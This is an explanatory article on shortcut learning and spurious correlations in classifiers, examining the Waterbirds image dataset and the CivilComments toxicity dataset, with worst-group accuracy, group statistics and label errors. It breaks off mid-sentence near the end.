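# Waterbirds and CivilComments: how image and text classifiers learn spurious correlations

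## Shortcut learning, spurious correlations and worst-group accuracy

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a written comment, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers collect correctly labeled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters of a model, usually a neural network, until its outputs match the labels. The model can learn to use any pattern that helps predict the label, even one unrelated to the task the developers intended. For example, if most of the cows in a photo collection stand on grass, detecting grass is a fairly good way to detect cows in that collection, but it fails for a cow on a beach.

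Researchers call such a rule a shortcut, and the pattern it relies on a spurious correlation. Waterbirds and CivilComments have become the standard datasets for studying both. In Waterbirds, the background of a photograph correlates with the type of bird in it, and in CivilComments, the mention of a demographic group in an online comment correlates with the label "toxic". Both datasets include annotations for the cue as well as the label, so researchers can count how often a model fails when the two don't match.

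### Decision rules and shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual account of the problem, bringing together failures that researchers had previously discussed under separate names. It sorts decision rules into nested sets. The largest set contains every possible way of mapping inputs to labels, and most of these are useless. A subset of these rules gives the right answers on the training examples, but some of them overfit, meaning they work only on those examples. A smaller set within that one also does well on new examples from the same source as the training data, which is what an ordinary test measures. The smallest set contains the intended solutions, which still work when the data differ systematically from the training data. A shortcut is a rule that passes the ordinary test but is not an intended solution.

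"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would classify these pictures correctly, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), so the training data didn't single out shape as the intended rule. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear anywhere.

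The shortcut depended on the network's architecture as well as the dataset. This network was fully connected, so every pixel position had its own weights. Geirhos and colleagues remark in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut. They likewise divide the causes of shortcut learning into opportunities in the data, which do not go away just because the dataset grows, and assumptions built into the architecture, the loss function and the optimiser. These assumptions include a tendency to learn simple features, known as simplicity bias.

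The same thing happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues cite a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that staff place in the corner of the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others.

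### Groups, average risk and worst-group risk

To measure how much a classifier relies on a shortcut, researchers distinguish the core feature of an input from its spurious attribute. The core feature is the part the task is meant to depend on, such as the bird in an image or what a comment says. The spurious attribute is a part that correlates with the label but isn't what the task is about, such as the image's background. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between an attribute and the label that holds in the training data but not in all the situations where the model should work.

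Formal versions tend to capture only the first half of that sentence. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, call a label $y$ and an attribute value $a$ spuriously correlated when, in the training distribution,

$$P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y).$$

Any informative attribute satisfies this condition, including the shape of the bird's bill. Whether the correlation counts as spurious depends on which attribute a person chooses as $A$. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, adds the condition that the attribute be non-predictive of the label. This must mean non-predictive in the task at large, because the attribute predicts the label rather well in the training data.

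A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. Two labels and two backgrounds give four groups, waterbirds on land being one of them. The correlation holds in the majority groups and breaks in the minority groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, the paper that introduced Waterbirds, set out the two quantities that nearly all later work compares. Let $\ell(\theta;(x,y))$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$ with label $y$, let $P_g$ be the distribution of examples within group $g$, and let $\pi_g$ be that group's share of the data. The risk on one group is its expected loss,

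$$R_g(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

and the average risk weights each group by its size:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(\theta)=\sum_g \pi_g\,R_g(\theta).$$

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$. A group with a tiny $\pi_g$ hardly affects that sum. The worst-group risk ignores the shares altogether:

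$$R_{\text{worst}}(\theta)=\max_g R_g(\theta).$$

Sagawa and colleagues derive the maximum group loss by asking how high a model's loss could be if the proportions of the groups changed in any way but their contents stayed the same. The loss on a mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when the mixture consists entirely of the worst group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a model to minimise this maximum instead of the average loss. Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy are the corresponding measures for the share of correct answers, with worst-group accuracy being the lowest accuracy in any group.

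Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can differ widely. Suppose a test set has 100 bird photographs, and the background matches the type of bird in 95 of them. One rule uses only the background and answers "waterbird" whenever there is water. Another uses only the bird. The birds are hard to tell apart, so this rule is right only 90% of the time, whatever the background.

| Group | Images | Background rule | Bird rule (expected) |
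|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 48 | 100% | 90% |
| Waterbirds on land | 2 | 0% | 90% |
| Landbirds on land | 47 | 100% | 90% |
| Landbirds on water | 3 | 0% | 90% |
| Average accuracy | 100 | 95% | 90% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 90% |

On data like these, the background rule is the right choice if the goal is high average accuracy. Its accuracy equals the share of images that follow the correlation, so it beats the bird rule as long as that share stays above 90%. If only half the images follow the correlation, the background rule's accuracy falls to 50%, while the bird rule's stays at 90%. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression models, in which relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss as long as the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. The example also shows that worst-group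 accuracy is unreliable when a group is very small. There are only two waterbirds on land, so a single photograph changes that group's accuracy by 50 points.

Real networks fall between the two rules. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds by ERM, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set and 60.0% on the worst group. A network that used only the background would have scored near zero on the worst group, so this one must also have used something about the bird. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious attribute was gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

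### Correlation, encoding and use

Papers on shortcuts often conflate three claims: that an attribute is correlated with the label in the data, that the network encodes the attribute, and that the network's predictions depend on it. These claims need different evidence, because a network may not encode a correlated attribute, or may encode it without using it to make predictions.

A text classifier does not necessarily rely on every spurious correlation in its training data. MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must say whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Ravuru and Srivastava report an odds ratio of 2.86 between the word "never" and the label "contradiction" in this dataset, so the odds of a contradiction are almost three times as high when the word is present. To test whether a model relies on such a cue, they had one language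 model rewrite examples to remove the cue but keep the meaning, had another check the rewriting, and measured how far the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue fell. Of ten cues, BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, depended on nine and its close relative RoBERTa on six. The method depends on the quality of the rewriting, since an edit that subtly changed the meaning would also change the prediction. Still, the data alone cannot explain the difference between the two models, because both were trained on the same data.

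Researchers usually test encoding with a probe, a small model trained to predict the attribute from the network's internal features. A successful probe shows that the features contain information about the attribute, but not that the classifier uses it. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, illustrate this with a pair of independent features $(M, Z)$ and a classifier that outputs the sign of $Z$. A probe recovers $M$ perfectly, yet changing $M$ never changes a prediction. On their definition, a classifier uses $M$ only if intervening on $M$ alone changes its outputs. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, either. If the features contain only $M^2$, they carry information about $M$, but no probe can recover its sign.

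Medical imaging is a more realistic test case. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They found that patients' age could be predicted to some extent from the networks' features, although the networks hadn't been trained to predict it. They then added a second output that predicted age, and adjusted its training signal to make the networks encode age more or less strongly. They did this on a balanced dataset, in which patients with and without the condition had similar ages, and on a biased one, in which the two groups were about eleven years apart. Among networks from which age could be predicted equally well, to within roughly nine years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age after training on balanced data and by 47%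 after training on biased data.

Brown and colleagues also report a skin-condition classifier that encoded age strongly and performed unequally across ages. The correlation between its unfairness and how strongly it encoded age was not statistically significant, so they conclude that a shortcut was not the cause. That result is weaker than it sounds, because the correlation was −0.177, compared with the −0.224 that they counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data.

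Some current work still treats information that a network encodes as information it uses. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, a software package for auditing medical image models, treat a shortcut as present whenever the features carry information about a sensitive attribute beyond what the label explains. Such a network would fail the audit even if its final layer ignored the attribute completely. *BiasFlow* (2026) is more careful. Its appendix notes that a probe for "Male" in a hair-colour classifier measures whether gender is recoverable, not whether the classifier uses it. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) examined segmentation networks, which label images pixel by pixel, on a version of Waterbirds. When bird type and background were strongly correlated, a probe could predict the background even from features averaged over the bird's own pixels. The background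 can therefore leak into the features that should describe the bird, but finding out whether this affects the prediction takes a further experiment, such as masking out one region and checking whether the prediction changes.

Worst-group accuracy measures a classifier's behaviour, so it provides indirect evidence of whether the classifier uses a spurious feature. A network that relies on the background would score low on waterbirds on land, but it could also score low because those photographs are harder to classify or because it saw too few of them in training.

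### What makes a correlation spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, that is, if two quantities vary together by chance or because a third drives both. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveyed 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that only 12, or 4%, relied on a causal definition. The others used practical criteria. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it fails to generalise to new data. Another 104 papers cited irrelevance to the task, 80 cited harm, and 53 cited a lack of resemblance to anything a person would use. Many papers gave more than one of these reasons.

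These criteria can conflict, as they do in both datasets. In Waterbirds, the background is non-causal, because painting a lake behind a sparrow does not make it a waterbird. Whether the link between background and bird type generalises depends on where one expects to use the model. In nature, ducks are found on water more often than sparrows are, so a person who sees a distant shape on a lake has good reason to think of a duck. Bell and Wang point out that Waterbirds assumes the background is irrelevant. They compare this link to the one between tides and the brightness of the night, which are both driven by the moon's phase. That link is spurious in the strict sense, yet stable enough to predict one from the other.

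Bell and Wang call it "a true, stable, yet unfortunate fact" that minority groups attract a great deal of online abuse. If a correlation is spurious only when it fails to generalise, the link between mentioning such a group and toxicity may not be spurious. The objection to using this link is that a filter that relies on it will remove harmless comments in which people merely say who they are. Better statistics would not settle that objection, since it concerns who bears the errors. People who apply the generalisation test also rarely say which new data a rule should generalise to. No rule works on every conceivable distribution, so without some limit every correlation would count as spurious.

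Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) attempt a more mathematical definition in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. They review three existing definitions of a shortcut feature: one that fails when the distribution shifts, one whose link to the label is not causal, and one that tiny adversarial changes to the input can break. They argue that under all three, the feature is easy to learn and wrong. Their own definition compares two features using pairs of inputs that share one feature and differ in the other. The score for a set of pairs is the share to which the model gives the same answer minus the share with the same true label. In the invented example, the background rule scores 0 − 1 = −1 on pairs with the same type of bird and different backgrounds, and 1 − 0 = 1 on pairs with the same background and different types of bird. The shortcut bias is half the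 difference between the two scores, here (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, which is its maximum. A rule that always identifies the bird correctly scores 0 on both sets of pairs, so its bias is also 0.

This definition usefully distinguishes shortcuts, which belong to a particular model, from spurious correlations, which belong to the data. It is also very broad. Li and colleagues prove that whenever a core feature exists and the model's accuracy is strictly between zero and one, some shortcut feature exists too, so a model that erred only on blurred photographs would have one. The formula leaves out ease of learning, which they name as half of what a shortcut is. The definition also takes the true label of every input as given. A bird's species determines its label, but somebody has to decide whether a comment is toxic, and readers do not always agree.

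## Waterbirds: classifying birds by the background

Waterbirds is an image dataset for classifying birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues built it to test whether a network classifies an object by the object itself or by its surroundings. They cut birds out of photographs in one dataset and pasted them onto scenes from another, so they could control how often each type of bird appeared on each type of background.

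### Building the images

The bird images come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph is labeled with its species and has a segmentation mask that marks the bird's pixels.

Sagawa and colleagues classed a species as a waterbird if it was on their list of seabirds (albatrosses, auklets, cormorants, frigatebirds, fulmars, gulls, jaegers, kittiwakes, pelicans, puffins and terns) and waterfowl (gadwalls, grebes, mallards, mergansers, guillemots and the Pacific loon). They classed every other species as a landbird, including kingfishers, although kingfishers live by water and eat fish.

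Waterbirds share no single visible feature. A pelican, a puffin and a mallard look rather different, so a network that classifies images by the bird has to learn many shapes for the same class.

The backgrounds are much simpler and come from only four categories of Places, a dataset of scene photographs. The water backgrounds are ocean and natural lake, and the land backgrounds are bamboo forest and broadleaf forest. There are no beaches, marshes or riverbanks, which a viewer might hesitate to label as land or water. Colour and texture alone probably separate most of the forests from most of the lakes.

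Sagawa and colleagues used the mask to cut each bird out of its original photograph, then pasted it onto one of these scenes. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, and the rest on the opposite background. A copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists each image's label, background and original species. Other researchers later used the species to check the labels.

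### Group sizes and base rates

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) gives the sizes of the four training groups. The sizes add up to 4,795 images, the total that Sagawa and colleagues report, and the smallest group has 56 images in both papers.

| Group | Training images | Share of the training set | Answer of a background-only rule |
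|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | right |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | wrong |

Classifying by the background alone gets 4,555 of the 4,795 images right, or 95.0%. Always answering "landbird" gets 3,682 right, or 76.8%. Using the background therefore raises accuracy by 18 percentage points, and identifying every bird correctly would add only five more.

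The two backgrounds are not equally informative. Of the training images with a land background, 98.4% show a landbird and 1.6% a waterbird. Of those with a water background, 85.2% show a waterbird and 14.8% a landbird. As odds, this gives

$$\frac{P(\text{landbird}\mid\text{land})}{P(\text{waterbird}\mid\text{land})}=\frac{3498}{56}\approx 62,\qquad \frac{P(\text{waterbird}\mid\text{water})}{P(\text{landbird}\mid\text{water})}=\frac{1057}{184}\approx 5.7.$$

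The difference comes entirely from the base rates. The 95/5 pairing is the same for both labels, so each background is about 19 times as common with its matching bird as with the other. But landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1, so the odds that a bird matches its background are about 62 to 1 on land (19 × 3.3) and 5.7 to 1 on water (19 / 3.3).

This makes the two minority groups unequally hard. A classifier that weighs the bird and the background exactly as the training data warrant should label a bird on land a waterbird only if its appearance is more than 62 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. A pelican seen from the side would meet that threshold, but a small dark bird with its head turned away might not. For a landbird on water, the corresponding threshold is only 5.7. Even a classifier with the best possible average accuracy would therefore tend to make more mistakes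 on waterbirds on land than on landbirds on water, and some of those mistakes would be due to the shortage of waterbirds rather than to the background.

The waterbird class covers roughly 45 species, so the 56 training images of waterbirds on land average little more than one per species. A network that relies on the bird itself can still learn what a puffin looks like from the images of puffins on water.

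### Balanced validation and test sets

Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's official test photographs for testing and set aside a random 20% of its training photographs for validation (choosing settings such as when to stop training). In these two sets they dropped the 95/5 pairing and put half of each kind of bird on land and half on water. Landbirds still outnumber waterbirds, but knowing the background no longer helps predict the label.

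The Waterbirds test set balances the backgrounds so that the rare groups have enough images. CUB leaves about 5,800 photographs for testing, and less than a quarter of them show waterbirds. With the training proportions, only about 65 would be waterbirds on land, and with the balanced proportions there are more than 600. If a network's true accuracy on this group is 60%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 6 points with 65 images and about 2 points with 600. Worst-group scores from an unbalanced test set would have been too imprecise to compare methods reliably.

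The balanced validation set is harder to defend as realistic, as Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge. A developer would normally split the available data at random, which would leave the validation set as skewed as the training set. It would then contain about 14 waterbirds on land, so each would change the group's accuracy by about 7 points. The researchers expected tuning on such a set to be noisier and more difficult.

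Researchers who tune on this set also have an advantage over a developer who hasn't noticed the correlation, because they have a sample in which the correlation is broken and every background is annotated. Jo and colleagues, following earlier work, choose both their settings and their stopping point by the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Scores obtained this way show how well a method can perform with that extra information.

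Balancing the test set also changes what an average means. If every test image counted equally, a background-only rule would score 50%. On new data with the training proportions it would score 95.0%. To report the second kind of figure, Sagawa and colleagues measured the accuracy $a$ in each group and weighted it by the group's share of the training set:

$$\text{average accuracy}=0.730\,a_{\text{landbird, land}}+0.220\,a_{\text{waterbird, water}}+0.038\,a_{\text{landbird, water}}+0.012\,a_{\text{waterbird, land}}.$$

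"Average accuracy" on Waterbirds usually means this reweighted figure, not the share of test images that a network gets right. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, barely affects it. If a network's accuracy on that group rose from 60% to 100%, the average would go up by less than half a point.

### What ordinary training produces

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 by ERM for 300 epochs, or passes through the training set. They started from pretrained weights, so the network already had visual features before it saw these images. They also stopped one run after a single epoch. In another, they lowered the learning rate and raised the penalty on large weights from 0.0001 to 1.0. A penalty this strong keeps a network from fitting every training example.

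| ERM training | Average, training set | Worst group, training set | Average, test set | Worst group, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 epochs | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| 1 epoch | 86.2% | 7.1% | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Strong weight penalty | 97.6% | 35.7% | 95.7% | 21.3% |

After 300 epochs the network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but it misclassified four in ten new images from the worst group. Evidently, it had fit the rare examples without learning a rule that worked on similar images. More careful tuning helped only a little. When Sagawa and colleagues chose the weight penalty and stopping point that gave the best worst-group validation accuracy, ERM reached 63.7% on the worst group and 97.0% on average.

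Still, the network must also have used the bird, because its worst-group accuracy was 60% and its average accuracy of 97.3% is higher than the 95.0% that the background alone can give.

The one-epoch run shows a much purer case of the shortcut. With batches of 128 images, one epoch is only 38 updates of the weights, and an average batch contains one or two waterbirds on land. The network's test average was already 93.8%, close to the 95.0% of the background rule, while its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. (The training average of 86.2% is lower, probably because it includes predictions from early in the epoch, when the network had learned very little.)

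The network's average accuracy of 93.8% is too high for it to have merely learned to answer "landbird" most of the time, which would also have ruined its score on waterbirds on land. Always answering "landbird" gives only 76.8%. If waterbirds on land were the worst group, as the base rates suggest, the network recognised about 7% of them. To reach its average, it must have recognised more than three quarters of the waterbirds on water, even if it got every landbird right. The two groups belong to the same class and differ systematically only in their backgrounds, so the network's answers depended heavily on the background.

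From the first epoch to the last, worst-group test accuracy rose from 6.7% to 60.0%, while average accuracy rose by 3.5 points. This suggests that the network began to use the background first and the bird later. The evidence is not conclusive, because it compares two points in training and the network started from pretrained weights. The network may have had usable features of both birds and backgrounds from the beginning, and training may have changed how much its output depended on each.

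The run with the strong weight penalty fits the same account. The network's worst-group accuracy on the training set was 35.7%, or 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Misclassifying the other 36 lowered its average training accuracy by only 0.75 percentage points. When a network cannot fit every image, using its limited capacity on so few does little to reduce the average loss that ERM minimizes. On the test set, this network classified only 21.3% of the worst group correctly. Sagawa and colleagues also conclude from these runs that ERM trades worst-group accuracy for average accuracy.

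### Landbirds with the wrong label

Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found two faults in Waterbirds, which they describe in *MaskTune*, a paper on a training method that hides the image regions a network has relied on. Some of the Places backgrounds already contain birds, so an image labeled "landbird" may show a sparrow in front of a lake with ducks on it. They removed such images by hand. They also found landbirds labeled "waterbird", which they attributed to similar species names.

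Jo and colleagues name three such species: the Western Wood-Pewee, the Eastern Towhee and the Western Meadowlark. All three names contain "tern", and terns are on the list of waterbirds. Somebody probably assigned the labels by searching the species names for words on the list, and matched "Western" and "Eastern" by accident. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, built a new test set from CUB photographs, and their table of habitats still lists the same three species under "water". It lists the Green-tailed Towhee, which is related to the Eastern Towhee but doesn't have "tern" in its name, under "land".

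Mislabelling three of the 200 species matters because the minority groups are so small. CUB has about 30 official training photographs per species, and about 24 of these remain after the validation split. The three species therefore account for roughly 70 training images, more than all the waterbirds on land. Because the pairing follows the label, about 95% of these images should have a water background. On those, a network that relies on the background matches the dataset's label, while a network that recognises a songbird does not, unless it learns the three species as exceptions. The error therefore makes training favour the shortcut slightly more.

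The mislabeling also distorts the test. The three species make up about 7% of the birds labeled as waterbirds, so about 7% of the test images in the group "waterbirds on land" really show landbirds on land. A network that correctly answers "landbird" for these images is marked wrong.

Taghanaki and colleagues report that the worst-group accuracy of ERM rose from 60% to 80.8% after they corrected the labels and removed images with extra birds. These fixes may not account for the whole gain, because the 60% is the published figure from Sagawa and colleagues and the 80.8% comes from a new training run by a different team. If the fixes did account for all of it, bad data would have caused about half of the network's errors on the worst group. Wrong labels in the test set can directly explain at most about 7 of the 21 points. The rest must come from some mixture of cleaner training data, the removal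 of images with extra birds, and differences in how the two teams trained their networks, but this comparison can't separate their effects.

Jo and colleagues found the label errors through an unexpected result. They had made a harder version of Waterbirds, in which the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. Group DRO, which trains for the worst group, scored 91.7% on the worst group in this version, higher than its 90.6% on the original dataset. They had corrected the labels of the three species while building the harder version, but the original still had the errors. On the original images with corrected labels, group DRO reached 94.1%, which was higher than its score on the harder version, as expected. The same correction raised the score of their own method, an extension of group DRO, from 90.8% to 95.1%.

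These gains of about four points are a better estimate of how much correcting the labels alone helps, at least for methods that already protect the worst group. The estimate may not apply to ERM, which is missing from the comparison on corrected labels. Taghanaki and colleagues measured 89.3% for group DRO on their own cleaned version, five points below the figure from Jo and colleagues. A difference of a few points between two papers may therefore reflect their versions of the data or their training settings as much as their methods.

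*Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) reports that the makers of another bird dataset found about 4% of CUB's species labels to be wrong. Most of these errors probably do little harm in Waterbirds, since people tend to mistake one gull for another, and both are waterbirds.

### What is artificial about Waterbirds

The images in Waterbirds are composites of cut-out birds and separate backgrounds. A mallard may appear in mid-air in a bamboo forest, lit from a different side than the trees. Every bird has cut-out edges, so their presence can't be used to predict the label. But the composites differ from ordinary photographs, and a network's accuracy on them may not match its accuracy on real photographs of ducks in a wood.

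Sagawa and colleagues also chose the strength of the correlation. They set the share of waterbirds on water at 95% rather than measuring it, and this choice affects how much a network gains by using the background. At 80%, a network would gain far more by learning the birds. The 60.0% worst-group accuracy is therefore a result for a ResNet-50 at one setting of the correlation, with 4,795 training images and three times as many landbirds as waterbirds. It is weak evidence of how strongly networks depend on backgrounds in general. Sagawa and colleagues released their scripts, so others can choose different backgrounds or group sizes.

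Wang and colleagues left the birds in their original photographs. They used a model that handles both images and text to label whether water was visible behind each bird, then grouped the photographs by those labels. These images are more natural, but the quality of the background labels depends on the model, and the researchers could not choose the group sizes. They kept only photographs that the models under study misclassified, and the resulting 500 test cases included 190 waterbirds without visible water and 18 with it.

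Because Sagawa and colleagues pasted the birds onto the backgrounds, they knew the background of every image and could make as many waterbirds on land for the test set as they needed. They could not add examples this way to CelebA, the set of celebrity portraits they also used. Its test set has 180 blond men among almost 20,000 portraits.

The control also makes the errors easier to interpret. Blond men in CelebA may differ from blond women in hair length or in how photographers light them, so a lower accuracy on blond men has several possible causes. In the Waterbirds test set, the waterbirds on land and on water have the same mixture of species and the same share of wrong labels, so if a network recognises far fewer of those on land, the background is the reason.

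## CivilComments: classifying comments by the people they mention

CivilComments is a dataset of online comments labeled "toxic" or "non-toxic". Its spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic group, such as Muslims, women or Black people. The correlation between these mentions and the labels comes from what people wrote about one another and how raters judged it, whereas in Waterbirds researchers chose how often each type of bird appeared on each background. This makes CivilComments more realistic than Waterbirds, but it also makes a classifier's errors harder to explain.

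### Template sentences and identity terms

Jigsaw, a technology group within Google, encountered this problem while building a toxicity classifier for Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Dixon, Li and colleagues report in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017) that early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The training data consisted of 127,820 comments, which human raters had labeled as toxic if they were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion.

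Dixon and colleagues traced the high scores to word frequencies in these data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the training data had the same share, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{gay})=\frac{P(\text{gay}\mid\text{toxic})\,P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{gay})}\approx\frac{0.03\times 0.096}{0.005}\approx 0.58.$$

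The same calculation works for other terms, although the results are rough because the published percentages are rounded.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Implied chance that a comment with the term is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
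| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

Comments containing "gay" were more often labeled toxic than non-toxic. The words "black" and "atheist" carried almost no information about the label.

An ordinary test set reveals little about this kind of error, because it contains few harmless sentences with these words. Dixon and colleagues therefore wrote templates, some toxic ("I hate all ...") and some not ("I am ..."), and filled the gaps with 50 identity terms. This gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Since every term appears in the same templates, a difference in error rates between two terms must come from the terms themselves. To sum up these differences, they compared the false positive rate for each term $t$, which is the share of its non-toxic sentences that the classifier flags, with the rate for all sentences:

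$$\text{false positive equality difference}=\sum_{t}\left|\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_t\right|.$$

Dixon and colleagues then changed the training data to test whether the imbalance caused the errors. They added 4,620 passages containing the affected terms from Wikipedia articles, assuming that encyclopedia text is not toxic. Raters confirmed this for 99.5% of a sample of 1,000. The additions brought the share of toxic comments for each term down to the overall share. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. For comparison, they trained other networks with 4,620 passages chosen at random.

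With the targeted passages, the false positive equality difference fell by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94. With the random passages, it rose slightly, to 77.72. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed in either case. The imbalance was therefore a cause of the errors. Adding targeted text that made up less than 4% of the training set reduced the difference between terms, but much of it remained.

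Dixon and colleagues distinguish this bias in the scores from unfairness in their use. The same classifier can disadvantage different people depending on how a website uses its scores. If the website deletes every comment with a high score, people will find it harder to discuss gay rights there. If moderators instead review high-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones immediately, comments containing the word "gay" may appear sooner than others.

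### From Wikipedia to Civil Comments

Template sentences are much simpler than real comments, and they can test only the words that someone thought to list. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced a large set of real comments annotated for both toxicity and the identities they mention. The comments came from Civil Comments, a platform for discussing online articles.

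The dataset has about 1.8 million comments. Raters labelled each one "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". For 450,000 of them, raters also selected from a list to answer questions such as which genders or religions the comment referred to. A human reader can recognise that "same-sex marriage" refers to gay people, which a search for the word "gay" would miss.

Borkan and colleagues used models to preselect some of these 450,000 comments so that raters would see identity mentions often. The dataset therefore can't be used to estimate how common such mentions are on the platform.

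Across the full dataset, 8.00% of comments are toxic. The share is higher among comments that mention an identity: 13.7% for women, 15.0% for men, 21.3% for transgender people, 22.8% for heterosexual people and 28.4% for gay and lesbian people.

Borkan and colleagues also tested two versions of the classifier behind Perspective API, Jigsaw's public service for scoring comments. They measured the AUC, which is how often a toxic text scores higher than a non-toxic one. An AUC of 1 means the toxic text always scores higher, and random scores would give 0.5. They compared toxic template sentences about other groups with non-toxic sentences containing the word "homosexual". The older version's AUC was 0.43, so the non-toxic sentence scored higher more often than not. The AUC was 0.98 when both sentences contained "homosexual".

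The classifier could evidently tell hostile sentences from friendly ones, but the word raised the scores of both. With a single cut-off for all comments, it would flag many of the friendly ones. Jigsaw trained the newer version with added non-toxic text, as Dixon and colleagues had proposed, and the first figure rose from 0.43 to 0.91. On real comments, the improvement was mostly limited to those under 100 characters, where the added text had been concentrated.

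### Eight identities and sixteen overlapping groups

Most research on spurious correlations uses a version of the data that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) prepared for *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for testing models on data that differ from their training data. This version contains the comments with identity annotations, divided into 269,038 for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing. All comments on the same article are in the same set, so a model can't score well on the test set by remembering the discussion of an article from training.

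At least ten crowdworkers reviewed each comment. A comment is labeled as toxic, or as mentioning an identity, if most of its raters said so. Koh and colleagues kept eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. "LGBTQ" and "other religions" each combine several smaller categories from the original data, which had too few comments to measure accuracy precisely. For example, "other religions" includes Jewish and atheist people.

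Combining the eight identities with the two labels gives 16 groups. Each Waterbirds image belongs to exactly one group, but a CivilComments comment can belong to several or none. For example, the invented comment "As a gay Muslim woman, I thought this article was fair" is non-toxic and mentions three identities, so it belongs to the non-toxic LGBTQ, Muslim and female groups. If a classifier flags it as toxic, accuracy falls in all three groups, but the error counts only once in average accuracy. A comment that mentions none of the eight identities, such as "The library closes at six", belongs to no group.

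The group sizes in the test set show how strongly each identity correlates with the label. Koh and colleagues say the proportions in the training set are similar.

| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,335 | 1,537 | 31.5% |
| White | 5,723 | 2,246 | 28.2% |
| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 1,216 | 27.5% |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 1,627 | 23.3% |
| Male | 12,092 | 2,203 | 15.4% |
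| Other religions | 2,980 | 520 | 14.9% |
| Female | 14,179 | 2,270 | 13.8% |
| Christian | 12,101 | 1,260 | 9.4% |

The counts add up to 71,854, with some comments counted in more than one row. At least 46% of the test comments therefore belong to no group and don't affect worst-group accuracy.

The correlation is much weaker than in Waterbirds, where the background predicts the label for 95% of the training images. Even among comments that mention Black people, more than two thirds are non-toxic. The most accurate rule based only on which identity a comment mentions would therefore label comments non-toxic for all eight identities. It would never flag a comment for mentioning an identity, but it would be useless for detecting toxicity.

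An identity mention can still affect the answer when a classifier combines it with the wording. As in Waterbirds, the odds show how much further evidence the data call for:

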